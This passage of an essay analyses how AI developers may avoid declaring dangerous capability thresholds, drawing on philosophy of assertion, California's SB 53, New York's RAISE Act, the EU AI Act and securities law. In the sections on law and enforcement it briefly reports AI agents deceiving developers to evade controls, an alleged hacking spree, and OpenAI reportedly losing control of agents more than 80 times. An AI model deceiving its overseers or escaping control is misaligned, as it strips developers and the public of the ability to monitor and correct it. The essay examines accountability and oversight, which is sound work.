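The sincerity norm, that speakers should assert only what they believe, is the weakest of several norms philosophers have proposed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on assertion notes an obvious objection, that it lets people assert things on a hunch. Timothy Williamson argues that people should assert only what they know. Others, including Jennifer Lackey, require good evidence instead.

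Suppose an executive says that a model is below a capability threshold. The table shows whether each norm permits this.

| The executive's situation | Belief norm | Knowledge norm | Evidence norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes the model has crossed, as the tests suggest | No | No | No |
| Believes it is below, but only on a hunch | Yes | No | No |
| Believes it is below on strong evidence, but it has crossed | Yes | No | Yes |
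| Has strong evidence that it is below, but privately disbelieves it | No | No | Yes |

Williamson defends the knowledge norm by pointing to the way people talk. "It is raining, but I don't know that it is raining" sounds almost contradictory. It also seems wrong to tell people that their lottery tickets have lost just because the odds were against them, however heavily. By the same reasoning, an executive who is 95% sure that a model is below a threshold should say only that it probably is.

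Critics object that this norm condemns honest mistakes. Someone who mentions having a cat at home, unaware that burglars have just taken it, seems to have done nothing wrong. Williamson replies that the statement was reasonable even though it broke the norm. Experiments have given conflicting results. In a 2013 study by John Turri, most participants thought a collector should not tell a guest she owned a watch that her inventory wrongly listed. Later researchers pointed out that the collector knew her inventory was sometimes wrong, and that participants may have taken "should" to mean "would it serve her aims". When researchers used different stories and questions, most people accepted well-supported statements that were false.

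The later studies favour the evidence norm, which would excuse a developer that tested thoroughly and still got the answer wrong. The evidence norm also suits official findings better than the belief norm. Lackey describes a teacher who believes in creationism but tells her pupils that humans evolved, because she recognises that the evidence supports it. An executive who is privately convinced that AI cannot help anyone build a weapon should likewise report what the tests show.

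How much evidence a claim needs may depend on the stakes. A cook who vaguely remembers leaving cheese out of a curry can tell a guest who mildly dislikes cheese that the curry has none, but can't tell that to a guest with a deadly allergy. A claim that a model cannot help a novice make a weapon is much closer to the allergy case.

On several accounts, anyone who asserts something commits to defending it when challenged or withdrawing it. Outsiders can therefore criticise a careless claim without proving that anybody lied. METR did this when it questioned the staff survey behind Anthropic's February finding and expected the company to correct its report.

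### Findings and decisions

In *How To Do Things with Words*, Austin distinguished utterances by what people do in making them. A speaker uses a verdictive to deliver a finding on a question of fact or value, as when a jury acquits or a doctor diagnoses. A speaker uses an exercitive to exercise a power, as when a manager dismisses an employee or a president grants a pardon. Austin called an exercitive "a decision that something is to be so", in contrast to a judgement that it is so. In a criminal trial, the verdict is a verdictive and the sentence is an exercitive.

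Some verdictives change people's status too. A cricket umpire who gives a batsman out thereby puts him out. But the umpire's call still "purports to be correct or incorrect", as Austin put it, whereas nobody would call a pardon incorrect in the same sense.

Searle (1975), in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, classified utterances partly by the state of mind that each kind expresses. An assertion expresses a belief and a promise expresses an intention, but a declaration such as "You're fired" has "no sincerity condition". A manager who says it with regret, or for a bad reason, has still dismissed the employee and has not lied.

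Searle also identified a mixed class, representative declarations, such as an umpire's call or a judge's verdict, which claim a fact and also settle what happens next. Institutions need such rulings, he argued, because arguments about the facts have to end before anyone can release a prisoner or send him to jail. Unlike someone declaring war, a judge or an umpire can lie in making such a ruling, because it has a sincerity condition.

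### Where a designation belongs

A capability designation fits Searle's mixed class because it both states a finding and creates duties. *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days* (Kovacs, 2026) reported Astra's designation as news about the model, and OpenAI itself worded the designation as a belief ("we believe").

A finding still seems to be subject to the norms of assertion when it is made official. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Which Kind of Norm?* describes Neri Marsili's argument that whatever norm governs plain assertions also governs stronger acts, such as warning, swearing and admitting. For example, someone who admits to eating all the biscuits needs at least as good grounds as someone who merely says so.

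There is still a serious case for treating a designation as a pure decision, like an appointment. Words such as "meaningful" and "many" are vague enough that a company's leaders must choose where the line falls. The company also wrote the rule, can rewrite it and hears no appeals. Anthropic's policy even ties the label "highly capable" to the company's own conclusion, so that conclusion can seem to be all that matters. Austin accepted that some of what judges do is exercitive, meaning that it exercises a power, and that even "I interpret" can be exercitive when an official says it. If designations are like this, outsiders can call a failure to designate irresponsible but not insincere.

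The way people argue about designations counts against the view that a developer is only deciding what to declare. METR and Anthropic discussed benchmark trends and staff estimates, which would be irrelevant if that view were right. An employer may decline to appoint someone because the salary would be too high, but a developer that cited the cost of safeguards as its reason for finding a model below the threshold would be giving the wrong kind of reason. Discretion in close cases does not turn a verdict into a decree, because Anthropic must still conclude that its model has certain abilities, and Austin defined verdictives as findings on matters that are hard to be certain about.

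The vaguer a threshold is, the stronger the case that a designation is purely a decision. If a company defined a threshold as the point at which its leaders consider stronger safeguards appropriate, a designation would be little more than a choice to add them.

Precautionary treatment, by contrast, is a decision. A company that treats a model as High without a finding has not concluded that the model is High, just as a doctor who isolates a patient before the test results arrive has not made a diagnosis. But companies usually also make a claim about their evidence. *OpenAI Warns Astra Model May Hit Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical capability. That claim could have been sincere or insincere regardless of what OpenAI decided to do about the model.

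### Avoidance without a lie

A developer that says "the model is below the threshold" while believing otherwise is lying. But none of the five forms of avoidance requires the developer to say anything it believes is false.

| Form of avoidance | What the developer may say | What would be insincere |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | That its evidence is still preliminary | Saying so when it considers the evidence sufficient |
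| Precautionary treatment | That it lacks definitive evidence | Saying so when it thinks it has such evidence |
| Redefinition | What the new rule is, and why the company changed it | Giving a false reason, or calling a change minor when it thinks it is major |
| A dropped category | Why the risk no longer qualifies | Giving a false reason |
| A missing document | Nothing | Nothing |

In Austin's terms, rewriting a threshold is an exercitive, an exercise of authority, because it is a legislative act. The new rule can be unwise or self-serving, but only what the developer says about the change and its reasons can be insincere. A developer that changes a rule without explanation gives critics less to challenge than one that publishes a long defence. Enforcing the sincerity norm strictly, while requiring nothing else, could therefore discourage openness.

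### True but misleading statements

Many people think misleading someone is better than lying to them. In a standard example, a dying woman asks her doctor whether her son is well. The doctor saw him in good health yesterday but knows he has since been killed. "He's fine" would be a lie, while "I saw him yesterday and he was fine" is true but likely to give her the same false belief.

In *Just go ahead and lie*, Saul argues that deliberately misleading someone is no better than lying to them, other things being equal, except in very special contexts. Webber (2023) argues instead that an ideally honest person regards lies as generally worse. *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty* contrasts Saul's case with Seana Shiffrin's view that lying is distinctively wrong, then defines dishonesty as a separate notion.

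Webber's side has some merit when the statement is a company report. Readers who catch a company misleading them without lying can still rely on its exact words, which they could not do after catching it in a lie. An expert can also ask about what the words leave open. But this helps only readers with the time and knowledge to notice the gaps, and most customers have neither.

Whichever side is right, the sincerity norm does not forbid a true statement that the speaker believes. A company that is 95% sure a model has crossed a threshold can write that it "cannot rule out" a crossing without breaking the norm.

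Anthropic's public statement in August 2026 that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its work is a harder case. Given its private estimate, the company probably believed the statement and so complied with the belief norm. But it privately found the opposite plausible, so it did not know the statement was true and did not comply with the knowledge norm.

None of these norms covers the other complaint, that the wording let readers imagine a figure much further from two. That complaint depends on a broader duty not to mislead. To show that Anthropic deliberately misled people, critics would need evidence of its intent, and none is public.

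### A duty to speak

The norms of assertion all restrict what people say but do not require them to say anything, so a developer can comply with all of them by publishing nothing. One possible fix is to add a duty to speak.

Lackey (2018) argues in *The Duty to Object* that people should object to statements they know to be false or unwarranted. Part of her reason is moral, since a false accusation can ruin someone's life. She also thinks people should help each other believe what is true, even when nothing practical depends on it. A researcher who knew that a colleague's data were inaccurate and said nothing would deserve the colleague's anger.

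In Lackey's view, the duty is greater for people with more knowledge, authority or social standing. It can also come from a role, as when a university president has to comment on an incident that only other people saw. The duty weakens when others have already corrected the record, and becomes pressing when everyone else is silent.

By these criteria, a developer with an unreleased model has an unusually strong duty to object, because hardly anyone else is in a position to speak. But the duty arises only when someone says something false or unwarranted. Outside experts told Nolan in July 2026 that OpenAI's research model seemed to have reached the Critical level. OpenAI arguably had a duty to correct them if they were wrong, but the duty gave it no reason to confirm their claim if they were right and had good grounds.

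The duty also leaves a lot of latitude. Lackey compares it to charity, because nobody could correct every falsehood they encounter, and she thinks it is strongest when speaking up is little burden. A developer could reply that a designation would cost it $100 million, as in the earlier example. That reply is only partly convincing, because most of the expense comes from safeguards and lost time, not from telling people what the tests showed. The developer also built the model, so it can hardly claim as much latitude as a bystander.

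Saying only part of what one knows can be worse than saying nothing. Lackey imagines two witnesses who know that neither of two suspects committed a murder. If one witness clears the first suspect and both say nothing about the second, the police may reasonably conclude that the second is guilty. A duty to report on capabilities should cover every threshold in a framework, because findings on some thresholds change how people interpret silence about the others.

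Staff may have duties of their own. In an interview with 3:AM, Lackey suggests that a group's structure can create norms requiring its members to share information, even if they would have no such duty as private individuals. This could apply to the members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. But outsiders should be careful about treating the silence of junior staff as agreement. *Silence and Objecting* (Lackey, 2018) criticises the theory that listeners may normally infer acceptance from silence, for ignoring how hard it is for some people to object.

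A developer might also escape a duty to speak by never finding out whether its model has a dangerous capability. Goldberg (2017) argues in *Should have known* that people sometimes should have known something even when their evidence didn't put them in a position to know it, because others legitimately expected them to. A company that promises to track a capability invites that expectation. OpenAI had no robust test for long-range autonomy when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. On Goldberg's view, whether the lack of a robust test is an excuse depends on what the public could fairly expect. The excuse is reasonable if nobody yet knew how to build a good test, but poor if OpenAI could have built one and gave it a low priority.

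### A signed answer

Another repair is to require an assertion at fixed times, whether or not the company makes a declaration. A named executive would state, for each threshold, whether the model or the company's progress has reached it. The answer would be yes, no or undetermined, and would include:

- the probability that the threshold has been reached;
- the interpretation the company gave to any vague words in the threshold;
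- the reasons for the answer, with the best evidence against it;
- if the answer is "undetermined", what would settle the question and by when.

The executive could then no longer avoid the question without openly refusing to answer. Anthropic's Risk Reports already come fairly close to this, because the company must discuss in them whether it believes it has crossed any threshold. But the policy doesn't require the company to give a probability, and including one would have made the August report much more informative.

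The probability also matters when the answer is "undetermined". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* points out that listeners normally understand a speaker who moves from a flat claim to "probably" as retreating from the claim. A company that could answer "undetermined" without giving a probability could retreat easily and repeat the answer for years, much as OpenAI and Anthropic have left their findings in biology open.

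Over time, outsiders could check a company's probability estimates. Suppose a company gives a 10% probability for each of ten models, and later evidence shows that four of them had crossed the threshold. If the estimates were sound and the cases independent, the chance of four or more crossings would be about 1.3%. This would be good evidence that the company's estimates were too low, though it would not prove that the executive had lied about any one model. The check works only if somebody eventually establishes which models had crossed, and a company may take several years to release ten major models.

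If a company changes a definition, it could answer under both the old and new wording for perhaps a year to show whether the change affected the result. It could also keep answering for dropped categories for a similar period.

A signed answer resembles court testimony, which may make people more careful about its literal truth. *Lying, Misleading, & What is Said*, a Times Higher Education review of Saul's book, gives the witness box as one of the special contexts in which misleading may be morally preferable to lying. Lawyers can ask witnesses follow-up questions and hold them to their exact words. Outside experts could do something similar with the reasons and probabilities in a signed answer.

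Under the proposal, if answering "yes" automatically triggered the duties, executives would have the same motive to avoid that answer as they now have to avoid a designation. If it triggered nothing, a company could answer "yes" and never designate the model. The inconsistency would at least be open. Austin noted that people who deliver a finding commit themselves to acting consistently with it, and a company willing to put off a designation might still find it hard to defend that inconsistency to its staff, its customers or a regulator.

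### Whether a company can believe anything

The sincerity norm concerns beliefs, and some philosophers think companies do not literally have beliefs. Yet people readily accuse companies of lying. The philosopher Marsili gives the example of Volkswagen, which lied about its cars' emissions and lied again when it denied cheating in the tests.

On one theory, a group believes whatever its members jointly accept as its position. In a piece for Oxford University Press, Lackey offers a counterexample. She imagines that every board member of the tobacco company Philip Morris believes that smoking is addictive and causes cancer, but that the board jointly accepts the opposite as the official position for financial reasons. The theory implies that the company sincerely believes what it claims in its advertisements. Lackey thinks it is obviously lying, and a reviewer of *The Epistemology of Groups*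 in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews found this objection compelling.

If Lackey is right, approval by a developer's leaders is not enough to make a negative finding sincere. Her account requires at least some of the relevant members to believe the finding. It leaves open cases where the people who ran the tests think a model has crossed the capability threshold and the executives who approve the finding do not.

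A signed answer largely avoids the problem, because the person who signs certainly has beliefs. The company could still choose a signer who knows little about the tests, or keep the signer poorly informed. This would be harder if the answer had to include the range of estimates among the staff who did the testing. Anthropic's survey of 16 employees could have provided that range if it had asked for probabilities and reported them unchanged.

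### Vague thresholds and convenient readings

A developer can be sincere or insincere about whether a model gives "meaningful" help, even though the word has no exact meaning, because vague words have clear cases as well as borderline ones. Someone can lie about whether a two-metre man is tall, and a developer can lie about whether a model gives meaningful help if novices in a trial succeed ten times as often with it as without it.

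In borderline cases the objection is largely correct. Two executives with the same evidence could sincerely give opposite answers without either breaking the norm. It helps if a company states its interpretation, because others can then check whether it applies the same one to its next model. When OpenAI said in the GPT-5.3-Codex card that it interpreted its framework as requiring fewer safeguards, critics could at least dispute that interpretation.

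Self-deception is a bigger problem. Executives who stand to lose a great deal from a designation may sincerely come to believe that the evidence falls short, and the sincerity norm gives no grounds for criticising them. The evidence norm does, because outsiders can ask whether the tests justify the belief. This is another reason for a signed answer to include the evidence against that answer.

### Norms without penalties

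Even a well-chosen norm may have little effect if breaking it has no consequences. Philosophers disagree about which norm governs assertion and what makes it binding. A written requirement would remove this uncertainty by stating the standard of evidence an answer must meet.

It could also say when a company need not answer in public. Kvanvig observes in *Norms of Assertion* that all sides in the debate accept that other considerations, such as a risk to someone's life, can outweigh these norms. A company might fairly argue that a detailed answer would help attackers. That would justify giving the details to a regulator in confidence, but would rarely justify a false answer.

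False assertions can bring social penalties. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce thought that people who assert something accept the penalties of social or moral law if it turns out to be false, unless they have a good excuse. A company caught giving a false answer would lose credibility, and some of its staff might leave. A signed answer would make exposure more likely, because investigators could compare it with the company's internal records.

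Whether this is enough depends on the sums involved. In the first example of the developer's decision, silence is cheaper even if exposure is certain, unless the penalty exceeds $60 million. A false answer with the same risks would save the developer just as much. Damage to a company's reputation could cost more or less than $60 million, and legal penalties for false statements would add to it. The calculation is different for the executive who signs, because they would bear personal blame for a false answer but receive only a small part of what the company saved.

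## What the law says about false, misleading and missing statements

Since January 2026, California law has allowed the state to penalize large AI developers that mislead the public about catastrophic risk. New York has passed a similar law, and the European Union requires developers to report their risk assessments to a regulator. Developers that sell shares in the United States must also obey much older laws against misleading investors.

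The table shows whether each law covers a developer that makes a false finding about a capability threshold, makes a true but misleading one, or makes no finding at all.

| Law | False finding | Misleading half-truth | No finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force | Yes, unless made in good faith and reasonable | Yes, with the same exception | Only indirectly, through duties to publish results and follow the framework |
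| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | As in California | As in California | As in California, but a state office may add reporting duties |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes, in information the regulator requests | Yes, in the same way | Largely, but the report goes to the regulator |
| US securities law | Yes, if it matters to investors | Yes, if it matters to investors | Not under the main anti-fraud rule; sometimes in a public share offering |

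### California's ban on misleading statements

SB 53 became law in September 2025. AGORA, an archive of AI legislation, reproduces the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts heavier duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

No covered developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not make such a statement about whether it is implementing and complying with its own safety framework.

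The second part of the ban matters because the law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must be able to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. It must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. Faster AI research is not on the list, so the first part of the ban might not cover a false statement about Anthropic's pace of progress. The second part probably would, because the research threshold is in the company's framework.

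Both parts exempt a statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was "reasonable under the circumstances". These conditions roughly combine the belief norm and the evidence norm, so the exception doesn't protect executives who sincerely believe a convenient finding that their own tests plainly contradict. A California State Assembly analysis lists this exception among the amendments to the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million.

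California goes further than the sincerity norm because it bans misleading statements as well as false ones. The state could have challenged Anthropic's public statement of August 2026 that AI had not yet doubled the company's pace, since Anthropic's private estimate was just below double. Anthropic would probably have won, because its central estimate supported the statement and honest experts disagreed about the true figure. But it would have had to defend the impression the wording gave as well as its literal truth.

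### What California requires developers to publish

A developer that says nothing cannot break a ban on misleading statements. SB 53 deals with silence mainly through separate duties, codified in *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* (Public.Law).

A large developer must publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. In the report, the developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report.

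Under this duty, a large developer that released a model six weeks before its model card, as xAI did with Grok 4 in 2025, would now break the law. Calling a model "experimental", as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, would be a weak excuse if the model were open to everyone, because the law exempts only access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model. OpenAI's argument that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model would depend on how much computing power went into training it, not on whether it was the company's best model.

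A summary of results need not say whether the model crossed a threshold. It can say only that the developer cannot rule this out. For models used only internally, a large developer sends summaries of its risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public may never learn about a finding on an unreleased model.

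SB 53 also requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks. Whether withholding a designation breaks this rule depends on the framework's wording. OpenAI attaches duties to models that "cross" a threshold, so the state could argue that a duty applied whether or not OpenAI declared a crossing. Anthropic ties some duties to its own conclusion that a model has crossed a threshold, so the state would struggle to show a breach if Anthropic never reached that conclusion. This gives developers a legal reason to make their duties depend on their own conclusions.

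A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This makes unannounced changes riskier, but a developer can still raise a threshold or drop a category if it publishes its reasons.

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but the definition is narrow. Most kinds require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The Hugging Face breach might qualify only under the remaining kind, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it and must show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

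The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. A fine of that size made almost no difference to the developer's decision in the earlier example. The rule on redactions may help investigators more. Developers may black out trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must describe and justify what they removed as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the original for five years, so an investigator can later compare the two versions.

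### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no developer could have violated it by early December 2026.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's ban and its exception almost word for word. Its publication duties are also nearly the same, although developers must describe their frameworks "in detail". They have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Private citizens cannot sue under the Act.

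New York could eventually do more about missing findings. The Act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that can write regulations and consider additional reporting or publication requirements. The office might use this power to make developers answer yes or no for every threshold, but the Act doesn't require it to.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents.

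A voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. Signatories define tiers of risk in a framework. When they bring a model to market, they give the Commission's AI Office a report on their risk assessment that explains why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. This makes it hard to stay silent about a covered risk, at least with the regulator. But a signatory could describe its own threshold as undetermined and still argue that the risk is acceptable. The public gets only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

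The Code also limits what a developer can achieve by dropping a category. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion and nuclear and radiological weapons, but a year later it listed harmful manipulation and all four types of weapons risk among the areas covered by its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to meet its legal duties in California and the EU.

Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The Commission can impose these fines for breaches of the Act's duties and for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to its requests for information. The word "incomplete" covers some omissions that California's ban does not.

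The Act's timetable allowed such fines from 2 August 2026. The Commission is not known to have fined a frontier developer yet. Breaking the voluntary Code is not itself an offence, so the Commission would have to prove a breach of the Act. The Act also mainly covers models that developers place on the EU market, and may not cover those they use only for research.

### Whether federal law overrides the states

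In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress can override one and a federal court can block one. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. No federal statute or court ruling appears to have displaced SB 53 or the RAISE Act by early December 2026.

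Duball wrote in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* in October 2026 that companies were starting to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework laid out by Trump. Such a framework would not by itself override state law. Duball also mentioned reports that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to escalate a probe of OpenAI and other developers. The commission can act against deceptive business practices, so it could take federal action against misleading safety claims.

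### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Within days, the Midas Project accused the company of breaking the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The group said OpenAI did not appear to have implemented the safeguards against a misaligned model that its framework lists for High cybersecurity capability. OpenAI repeated its position from the system card that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were required only when this capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy.

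The table applies SB 53 to the dispute, with the best argument for each side, whether or not that side has made it publicly.

| Element | For a violation | Against a violation |
|---|---|---|
| The law covers the company and model | OpenAI is a large developer, and called this its most capable programming model | OpenAI said it complied with SB 53 and did not publicly dispute that the law applied |
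| Failure to comply with the framework | OpenAI conceded that the text could be read as requiring the safeguards | The safeguards address a danger that arises only if a model can act alone for long periods |
| Misleading statement about compliance | OpenAI announced that it was activating the High safeguards, but left one out | The system card disclosed the gap and OpenAI's interpretation |
| Good faith and reasonableness | OpenAI noticed the ambiguity before release and chose the reading that suited it | Substitute tests and expert judgement, including that of the Safety Advisory Group, supported its view of the model |
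| Unpublished change to the framework | The note in the card changed the rule, so a new version was due by 7 March | The note explained the rule without changing it |
| Missing transparency report | The card gave no full account of internal safeguards | OpenAI published the card with the model, and it summarised the tests and their results |

The charge of failing to comply with the framework is the strongest, because the good-faith exception covers only statements. If a court read the framework as the Midas Project does, OpenAI's honest belief in another reading would not excuse the violation, though it might reduce the fine. The charge of making a misleading statement is much weaker, because anyone who read the whole card could see what OpenAI had not done.

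A court would first have to interpret the framework. Judges often read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, which would favour the Midas Project, but a safety framework is not an ordinary contract. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had read the relevant documents, didn't find them ambiguous. OpenAI might also argue that the duties for High models didn't apply because it had never determined that the model was High. That argument would be weakened by the statement of its chief executive, Sam Altman, that the model was the first to reach that level.

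If the court accepted OpenAI's reading, the case would depend on whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI gave critics some support by writing in its system card that results on simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model and saw it make progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis. The Midas Project added that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

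Some evidence also supported OpenAI. When Irregular tested the model, it often asked for hints or gave up, despite instructions not to. And although the model was more autonomous than earlier ones, it may not have been autonomous enough to sabotage research or escape. The state would have to prove its case, which would be difficult without a robust test of autonomy, so OpenAI could benefit legally from not having built one.

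Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. A company can choose its own safety framework and change it, as long as it follows the current version and is honest about it. On that view, OpenAI's mistake was one of timing, because it would have had a much easier defence if it had revised the framework before releasing the model.

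### What the authorities have done since

In February the California attorney general's office declined to tell Nolan whether it was investigating. It does not appear to have taken any public action over GPT-5.3-Codex. After the Hugging Face breach, Johnston raised the matter again, telling Nolan that the model behind the attack "clearly has long-range autonomy" and asking where the safeguards were.

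The breach led to a subpoena and a lawsuit. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced the subpoena to OpenAI at the end of September, as part of a formal investigation. On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company in San Francisco, according to Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026).

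California Attorney General Bonta alleges in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI misled customers and the public by assuring them that it tested models in secure environments under robust monitoring. He also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

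The caption of the complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The unfair competition law helps the state because it covers statements likely to deceive the public, doesn't require proof of intent, and has no written exception for good faith. A breach of another statute can also support a claim under it, so the state could still rely on a breach of SB 53. The penalty is at most $2,500 per violation, but a court might count violations by the number of people misled, and 400 violations would match SB 53's $1 million maximum for a single violation.

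CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the lawsuit also accuses OpenAI of repeatedly obstructing the investigation and withholding details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company". Even if a company doesn't have to disclose a finding to the public, it may have no right to withhold it from an investigator with a subpoena.

### Securities law as a second route

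Investors and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can also act against misleading statements. The main anti-fraud provision, Rule 10b-5(b), forbids false statements of material fact in connection with the sale of securities. It also forbids leaving out a material fact if the omission makes other statements misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The rule covers private share sales as well as the stock market. Investors must show that the company intended to deceive or was at least reckless.

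A subsidiary of Macquarie Infrastructure stored a high-sulphur fuel oil, and a coming international limit on sulphur in shipping fuel threatened demand for it. Investors sued because Macquarie had not discussed the limit, although SEC rules require companies to disclose known trends likely to affect their results. In 2024 the US Supreme Court held unanimously in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* that a pure omission cannot violate Rule 10b-5(b), even if another rule required disclosure. An omission violates the rule only if it turns something the company did say into a half-truth. Justice Sonia Sotomayor illustrated the difference with a child who ate a whole cake, who commits a pure omission if he tells his parents nothing and a half-truth if he tells them he had dessert.

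Under this ruling, a developer that tells investors nothing about its thresholds does not break Rule 10b-5(b) by hiding that it has crossed one. It faces more legal risk if it warns investors that it "may" cross a threshold when it privately believes it already has. A federal appeals court has allowed investors to sue Alphabet and Facebook for describing a risk as hypothetical when it had already materialised.

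The court interpreted only one part of the anti-fraud rule, and the SEC can still enforce its own disclosure rules. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 applies when a company sells shares through a registration statement, as Anthropic was preparing to do in late 2026. It covers false statements and half-truths. Unlike Rule 10b-5(b), it can also cover a pure omission, if the company leaves out a material fact that the rules require it to state. Buyers don't have to prove intent.

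Section 11 applies to the registration statement as it stands when it takes effect, so a company can avoid liability by correcting an earlier draft. Anthropic therefore had a strong reason to update its account of its research pace in successive filings, whatever its other motives.

Calling a finding an opinion does not always protect a company from liability. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement can mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about the basis for that opinion. If a company wrote that it believed no model had crossed a threshold, but did not mention that most of its testers disagreed, investors might have a case.

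No SEC rule mentions capability thresholds, so a developer has to disclose a crossing only if it is material to the business. A designation that would halt development for months would very likely be material, while one that requires only more monitoring might not be. Securities law is therefore most useful where a designation would be expensive, which is also where a developer has the strongest motive to avoid it. But the law protects investors' money, and shareholders who bought before the news came out lose nothing if a crossing endangers the public but raises the share price.

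### Whether liability leads developers to say less

A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued that the ban on misleading statements gives companies an incentive to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. The commenter thought saying nothing in interviews and blog posts would probably be even safer than choosing words carefully. *Macquarie* creates a similar incentive, because a company that tells investors only part of the truth takes on a risk it would avoid by saying nothing.

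The incentive to leave information out is weakest for documents the law requires, since a developer that omits its test results breaks a different rule, and stronger for information that developers volunteer. Critics of the GPT-5.3-Codex release based much of their case on what OpenAI had volunteered in the system card about its ambiguous framework and the limits of its internal monitoring, so a cautious lawyer might advise the next company to leave such passages out.

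Developers may also promise less. A large developer can violate SB 53 by failing to follow its own framework, even in good faith, so every precise commitment is a potential violation. OpenAI now has two documents, the Frontier Governance Framework and the Preparedness Framework, and describes the second as including practices that go beyond legal requirements. If only the Frontier Governance Framework counts as its framework under SB 53, OpenAI might break a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework without violating that part of the law. Press coverage is also unclear about which commitments are binding. Nolan reported in February that OpenAI's safety commitments were legally binding in California, but in July described the Preparedness Framework as voluntary.

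Little evidence so far suggests that SB 53 has stopped the largest developers from disclosing dangerous capabilities. Since it took effect, OpenAI has made its first Critical designation and Anthropic has declared its research threshold met. But both companies were under unusual scrutiny, and nobody seems to have measured what companies would have published without the law. The good-faith exception and low fines should also limit how much the law discourages disclosure. A lawsuit like California's could bring much larger penalties and may do more to make companies cautious.

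A company worried about liability might make its statements vaguer before it withholds them. A stated probability of 20% can look badly wrong later, and an investigator can compare it with internal estimates. "We cannot rule it out" is much harder to prove false, so the company has a reason to prefer that wording, even though it gives readers far less information.

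## Detecting avoidance from the public record

A state attorney general can subpoena a developer's internal emails, but other outsiders have to work from public documents with known dates. A researcher can save each system card and each version of a safety framework, and record when models are released. Outside evaluators publish reviews, developers report incidents, and a company that wants to sell shares files statements with the SEC. Executives and staff also post remarks that sometimes go further than the official documents.

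Companies revise their web pages, so the researcher needs a dated copy of each one. Outside reviews change too. METR (2026) published an original and an updated version of its review of Anthropic's February risk report, and described the differences.

### Who already keeps track

The Midas Project, the watchdog that complained about GPT-5.3-Codex, runs a dashboard, Watchtower, that records changes to companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher sorts the group's recent cases by whether companies evaded, ignored or changed the rules, but doesn't score the companies. In an earlier project, The Midas Project (2025) checked sixteen companies against the promises they made at the Seoul summit and found that most, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully kept them.

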